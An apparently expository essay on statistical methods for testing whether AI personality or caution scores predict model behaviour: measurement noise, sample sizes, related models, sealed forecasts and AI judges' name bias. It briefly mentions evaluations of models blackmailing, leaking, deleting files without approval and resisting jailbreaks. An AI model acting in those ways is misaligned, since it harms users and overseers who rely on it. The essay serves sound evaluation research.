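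Sometimes the overlap is deliberate and useful. Schmidt and Hunter found that adding a work sample test, in which applicants do part of the actual job, to a test of mental ability raised the correlation with job performance from 0.51 to 0.63. The bank could do the same by giving each model 50 risky office tasks and using the results to predict its behaviour on the next 10,000. Such a trial might well predict better than any questionnaire, but its success wouldn't show that the model has a general trait of caution. The AgentHarm safety score's strong link with resistance to jailbreaks is a similar case.

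## How can a blind test give a trustworthy answer with few, related models?

A caution score can also seem to improve on the baseline's predictions because the researchers measured the baseline badly. Similarly, in one simulated summer, ice cream sales still seemed to predict swimming pool deaths after a poor control for temperature. When Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 10,000 summers, the false link remained in 92% of them.

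### Noise in the baseline

Suppose a model's true verbosity correlates at 0.60 with its caution score and at 0.60 with the share of risky tasks it declines, and nothing else connects the two (the numbers are invented). The score and the behaviour then correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, and controlling for true verbosity would reduce this to zero. But the researchers only have the average answer length on a small set of prompts, which has a reliability of 0.50. Noise multiplies each of its correlations by the square root of the reliability, so they fall from 0.60 to 0.424. The square of 0.424 is 0.18, and the partial correlation is

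(0.36 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.22.

Using more prompts per model reduces the noise. If every prompt is equally informative, four times as many would raise the reliability from 0.50 to 0.80, and nine times as many to 0.90.

| Prompts per model | Reliability of answer length | False partial correlation | Chance it is significant with 25 models | Chance with 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.50 | 0.22 | 18% | 88% |
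| 4 times as many | 0.80 | 0.10 | 7% | 30% |
| 9 times as many | 0.90 | 0.05 | 6% | 12% |

Adding models makes the mistake more likely, because a larger sample makes any correlation easier to detect, including a false one. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the error rate typically peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. When reliability is below that range, few correlations are significant, whether true or false.

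Even if the bank in this example only wants good predictions and doesn't care why the score helps, it would do better to measure length on more prompts than to add the score. The noisy length measure explains 18% of the variance, and adding the score raises that to 22%. Length measured on nine times as many prompts would explain 32% by itself.

Refusal-type measures can be reliable enough for a blind test. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's items into random halves and compared the models' scores on the two halves. Every benchmark with many items had a reliability of at least 0.96, while their two-scenario test of blackmail and leaking had a reliability of 0.70. They ran each model only once, so these figures don't account for variation between runs.

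If researchers can't collect more answers, they can correct for the noise. In the notation used earlier for a single baseline predictor, with α as that predictor's reliability, the corrected partial correlation is

(α·r_yx − r_yb·r_xb) / √((α − r_yb²)(α − r_xb²)).

In the example this gives zero, as it should. But the result depends heavily on α. Assuming 0.70 instead of 0.50 would give a partial correlation of 0.14, and assuming 0.40 would give −0.16. Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible reliabilities. In one of their examples, a score for honesty and humility improved the prediction of people's drug use only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least 0.78, but the actual average was about 0.74.

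Latent-variable models estimate the reliability from the data. Researchers would measure refusals on several separate sets of prompts, and the statistical model would treat whatever the sets have in common as the true tendency to refuse. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this method with ordinary regression on 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires, both of which measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regression, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting a behaviour, but in the latent-variable models they almost never did. Ordinary regression could likewise make two companies' caution scores look like measures of two different traits.

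The method needs a lot of data. To detect a true partial correlation of 0.30 when the predictor overlaps strongly with the baseline, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 80 cases if the baseline was measured perfectly, 180 if its reliability was 0.80, and 1,200 if its reliability was 0.40. In *Problems with "incremental validity"*, the statistician Gelman agreed with their diagnosis and with using latent variables, but thought that structural equation modelling, which they recommend, often makes things worse. He added that researchers may have to give up some of their goals because certain effects can't be separated. Yarkoni replied that he disliked how people commonly use the technique, not the technique itself. With a few dozen AI models, the practical remedy is to measure the baseline on many prompts and use the correction as a check.

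A seller might also enter its caution score and the refusal rate into the same regression, find that only the score is significant, and conclude that the score is the better measure. But even if the two are equally good, only one may be significant by chance. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that, at the worst sample sizes, someone reasoning this way would typically find a difference between equally good predictors 50% to 65% of the time. The seller should instead test whether the two partial correlations differ.

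### How many models does the test need?

To detect a partial correlation of ρ in 80% of studies, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

n = (2.80 / artanh ρ)² + 3 + k

models, where k is the number of controls. The function artanh (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) rescales correlations so that their sampling error is about the same at every size. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

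| True partial correlation | Models needed before adding controls | With three numerical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.40 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 88 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 197 |

Contreras likewise estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Controlling for which of 17 developers made each model adds 16 control variables, which would raise the number of models needed to detect a partial correlation of 0.40 from 47 to 63.

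With 25 models and three controls, a study would detect a true partial correlation of 0.40 only 45% of the time, and one of 0.20 only 14% of the time. A partial correlation has to reach 0.42 to be significant in a study of this size, so if the true value is 0.20, any significant positive estimate would be more than double that.

Noise in the criterion increases the number of models needed. In Contreras's study, the human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62. A true correlation of 0.40 with guardedness would show up as about 0.31 in such ratings, and detecting a correlation of that size takes 77 models before adding any controls.

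There are probably enough models to find a strong link, but there may not be enough with complete data. *One Capability or Many?* used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 548 entries, of which only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the analysis. The same model could appear several times with different reasoning settings, so counting each setting as a separate model would overstate the sample size.

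Researchers could also enlarge the sample by testing new models as they come out. They would have to decide in advance when to stop, because checking for significance after every release and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false positive rate far above 5%.

### Why siblings count for less

If OpenAI decided that its models should always ask before deleting anything, all four of its models in Contreras's sample might change at once, and four data points in the regression would reflect a single decision. Models from the same developer often share training data as well.

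A standard adjustment gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. If each developer contributes m models, the effective number of models is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ_x·ρ_e),

where ρ_x is the correlation between siblings' readings and ρ_e is the correlation between the regression's errors for siblings. Take 0.5 for the readings and 0.75 for the errors, which is close to what Chiu and colleagues' data suggest once we allow for the number of developer labels. Sixty models from ten developers are then worth about 21 unrelated ones, while sixty models from 30 developers are worth about 44. It is therefore better to add developers than to add more versions from the same ones, though there may not be 30 suitable developers.

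Models from different developers can be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. They came from a mix of companies and non-profit groups but fell into only six sets of related models. The tests also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. When a model's history is secret, *PhyloLM* (2024) can help. It adapts a method that geneticists use to build family trees of species, treating the words a model generates like variants of a gene. The method correctly recovered known model families.

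Even models with no known connection can behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same provider or architecture tend to make the same mistakes, and that larger, more accurate models do too, even when their providers and architectures differ. So no way of grouping models will make the groups completely independent.

Resampling by developer gives a more realistic margin of error than treating the models as unrelated. It works like Thellmann and colleagues' bootstrap, except that the researcher draws developers instead of single models and includes all of each drawn developer's models. The middle 95% of the resampled results forms the interval.

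This interval can still depend heavily on a few models. Wang and colleagues' strongest result was the link between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which had an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled developers. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have been −0.22 to 0.90. In their comparison of AgentHarm and R-Judge scores, leaving out one developer could move the correlation from 0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

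In the held-out developer test, a developer with many models can dominate the average error. Researchers can prevent this by averaging errors within each developer before averaging across developers.

Related models cause a different problem when they serve as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, although fewer than one such case would be expected if they erred independently. The number of effective votes is

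k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this comes to about 2.2. Adding any number of similar judges would never bring it above 2.6. A large panel of AI judges is therefore no substitute for checking some of the ratings against people's.

### The test, step by step

Researchers should first write down the criterion as something they can count, such as the number of folders a model deletes without approval in 200 office tasks. They also need to list the baseline predictors, the models, the method for combining predictors and a rule for missing results.

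The choice of prediction method can change a test's result. *One Capability or Many?* tested whether several ability factors predict a benchmark score better than one general factor does. The several factors predicted better with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, and the plan didn't include a rule for which kind of method would determine the result. The study also shows how to build a baseline in stages, starting with release date and scale alone and then adding more complex predictors, so readers can see what each stage contributes.

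Next, the researchers should say what would count as success. They could require the caution score to reduce the baseline's squared error on new models by at least 5%, with an interval from resampling developers that excludes zero. They should base the 5% on how much an improvement would be worth to the buyer. The threshold is useful only if they stick to it. *One Capability or Many?* predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the share of variance carried by its main factor by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and the study counted the prediction as failed.

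The researchers then fit two prediction rules on existing models, one using the baseline alone and the other adding the score. After that, neither rule may change. For each new model, they collect the baseline facts and the personality reading, then calculate a forecast from each rule before anyone measures the behaviour.

The researchers should seal the readings and forecasts by publishing a hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. It reveals nothing about the contents, but once the researchers release the file, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the original. An independent service should record the date. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but no outside party timestamped the notes, so they treated all their analyses as exploratory. Blandfort and Pawar came closer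 to a sealed test by fixing their claims before scoring their frozen test data.

The behavioural test needs new prompts, because developers may have trained their models on published prompts, and the people who designed the reading may have adjusted it to fit those prompts. Testing unreleased models is also better, because neither an AI judge nor a human rater can have read about how they behave. If developers won't give access before release, researchers could take the readings on release day, seal them, and then immediately measure behaviour on new tasks.

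The people who grade the behaviour should not know the model's name or its caution score. The researchers then score both forecasts on the same models with the same rule, such as squared error or log loss. They should calculate the difference in error for each model before resampling developers, so that models with large errors under both forecasts don't add unnecessary noise.

### Is the judge just recognising the maker?

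Sealing a reading stops researchers from adjusting it once they know the behaviour, but it doesn't stop a judge from guessing who made the model. The simplest precaution is to remove names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three AI models to rate the writing in four texts, changing only the filename to suggest that the text came from a person, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or no particular source. Each judge scored every combination 152 times.

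The average effects of filenames were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score for one text differed by 0.85 points between two filenames, almost half the gap between its highest-rated and lowest-rated texts. Claude didn't consistently favour its own name. Compared with its rivals' names, that name lowered Claude's score for one text by 0.56 points and raised it for another by 0.75. Because the bias depends on the text, researchers can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount for each name.

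Popov studied ratings of writing quality, and names could affect ratings of character differently. But *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) also found that names affect ratings. AI judges rated answers 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when the answers were falsely labelled with the judge's own name.

Classifiers can often identify a model's developer from its writing, so hiding names isn't enough. Three further controls can show how much of a reading's success comes from recognising the developer.

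In a name-only forecast, a person or an AI model predicts behaviour from the tested model's name alone. If that forecast does as well as one based on the full personality profile, the bank can ignore the profile. Blandfort and Pawar's study shows why the comparison is needed. They told their outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, which model it was assessing, so some of its accuracy may have come from what it already knew about that model. For an unreleased model, the name reveals little beyond the developer's reputation.

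Paraphrasing reduces the clues in the writing about which model produced it. One separate AI model should rewrite every answer, so that its style affects them all alike, and the judge then rates the rewritten versions. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written an answer. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

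| Version of the answer | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Fully paraphrased | 72% |
| Paraphrased, with formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 56% |

Rewriting reduced accuracy more in a narrower test. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, used texts about financial risk from seven models. A classifier identified the source of 98.7% of the originals, 53.1% of the paraphrases and 29.0% of the versions rewritten to match the style of human company reports. But a similar classifier trained on examples of the rewritten texts was more than 99% accurate, so the texts still contained clues to their source that the first classifier wasn't trained to use.

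A model's choice of what to say can identify it, even when its wording has been changed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story constraints from a list of 200. A simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 48% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A paraphrase that preserves these choices will preserve the clues they give. Researchers should therefore ask the judge, after each rating, to name the model that produced the text, to measure how much recognition remains.

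A researcher can shuffle the readings within each family without hiding anything. The researcher swaps the caution scores of siblings, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, recalculates the forecasts with the same prediction rule, and repeats this for many arrangements. Each family keeps the same set of scores, so the shuffled scores retain any information about the family as a whole. If the correct arrangement predicts no better than the shuffled ones, the test has found no evidence that differences between siblings' scores help predict their behaviour.

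The shuffle control needs families with at least two models each. Five pairs can be arranged in 32 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 3%. Four pairs are too few to reach the 5% threshold. A sample with two models from each of many developers would suit both the shuffle and the main comparison.

### What the possible results would mean

The best result for the caution score would be to clearly beat both the name-only forecast and the shuffled scores on models from new developers. The bank could then treat the score as information about individual models and compare the gain with the cost.

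If the score improves the forecasts but shuffling it within families makes no difference, it might still help the bank judge a developer it doesn't know, as long as the improvement holds for held-out developers. It wouldn't help the bank choose between two versions from the same developer. If the name-only forecast is just as accurate, the score isn't worth buying for known models, though it might still be useful for models whose names the forecaster doesn't recognise.

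An improvement that disappears after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. The judge may have been recognising the developer, or the rewriting may have removed the hedges and warnings that made a model sound cautious. The shuffle can help, because the judge couldn't work out which sibling is more careful from recognising the developer alone. It could do so by recognising the exact model, but that is harder. Using all their text measures, Modarres and colleagues could tell two Llama models apart only 61% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

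If the score does not improve predictions, the conclusion depends on the margin of error. With three controls and unrelated models, an observed partial correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.42 for 25 models, and from −0.14 to 0.14 for 200. The smaller study would leave the question open, while the larger one would rule out all but a weak link. Either result would apply only to the behaviour tested.

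### Which data already exist?

Contreras's released data are the best starting point, because they include questionnaire answers, writing samples, human ratings and word counts for the same 25 models. They lack a usable refusal rate. Contreras tried counting phrases typical of refusals, but people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded. Researchers could add refusal rates, sizes and release dates and use the data as a rehearsal, but not as a blind test, because the results are already public.

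The rehearsal would need size estimates for closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested its size-estimation method on 93 open models, leaving out one at a time, and 72% of its estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. Such estimates are noisy, so size would need the same correction as noisy measurements of answer length.

| Data the test needs | What existing datasets supply | What is still missing |
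|---|---|---|
| Personality readings | Questionnaire answers and ratings of writing for 25 models (Contreras) | Readings sealed before anyone measures the behaviour |
| Later behaviour | Results for 12 model entries on nine evaluations (Blandfort and Pawar) and jailbreak results for 41 models (Wang and colleagues) | Results on new prompts for the same models as the readings |
| Developer and family | Public for nearly every model | A check for undisclosed relatives, perhaps with *PhyloLM* |
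| Size | Public for open-weight models, with rough estimates for closed ones (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) | Exact sizes of most closed models |
| Release date | Dates for 548 leaderboard entries (*One Capability or Many?*) | Dates for models not on the leaderboard |
| Refusal rate | Refusals of harmless requests for up to 20 models (Wang and colleagues) | Rates for the models with personality readings |
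| Answer length | Word counts for 2,500 answers (Contreras) | Lengths on a separate set of requests that every model answers |
| Name-only forecasts | None | Forecasts made before anyone measures the behaviour |
| Readings from paraphrased text | 2,500 original answers to paraphrase (Contreras) | The paraphrases and new ratings of them |
| Readings shuffled within families | Four developers with two to four models each (Contreras) | More developers with at least two models |
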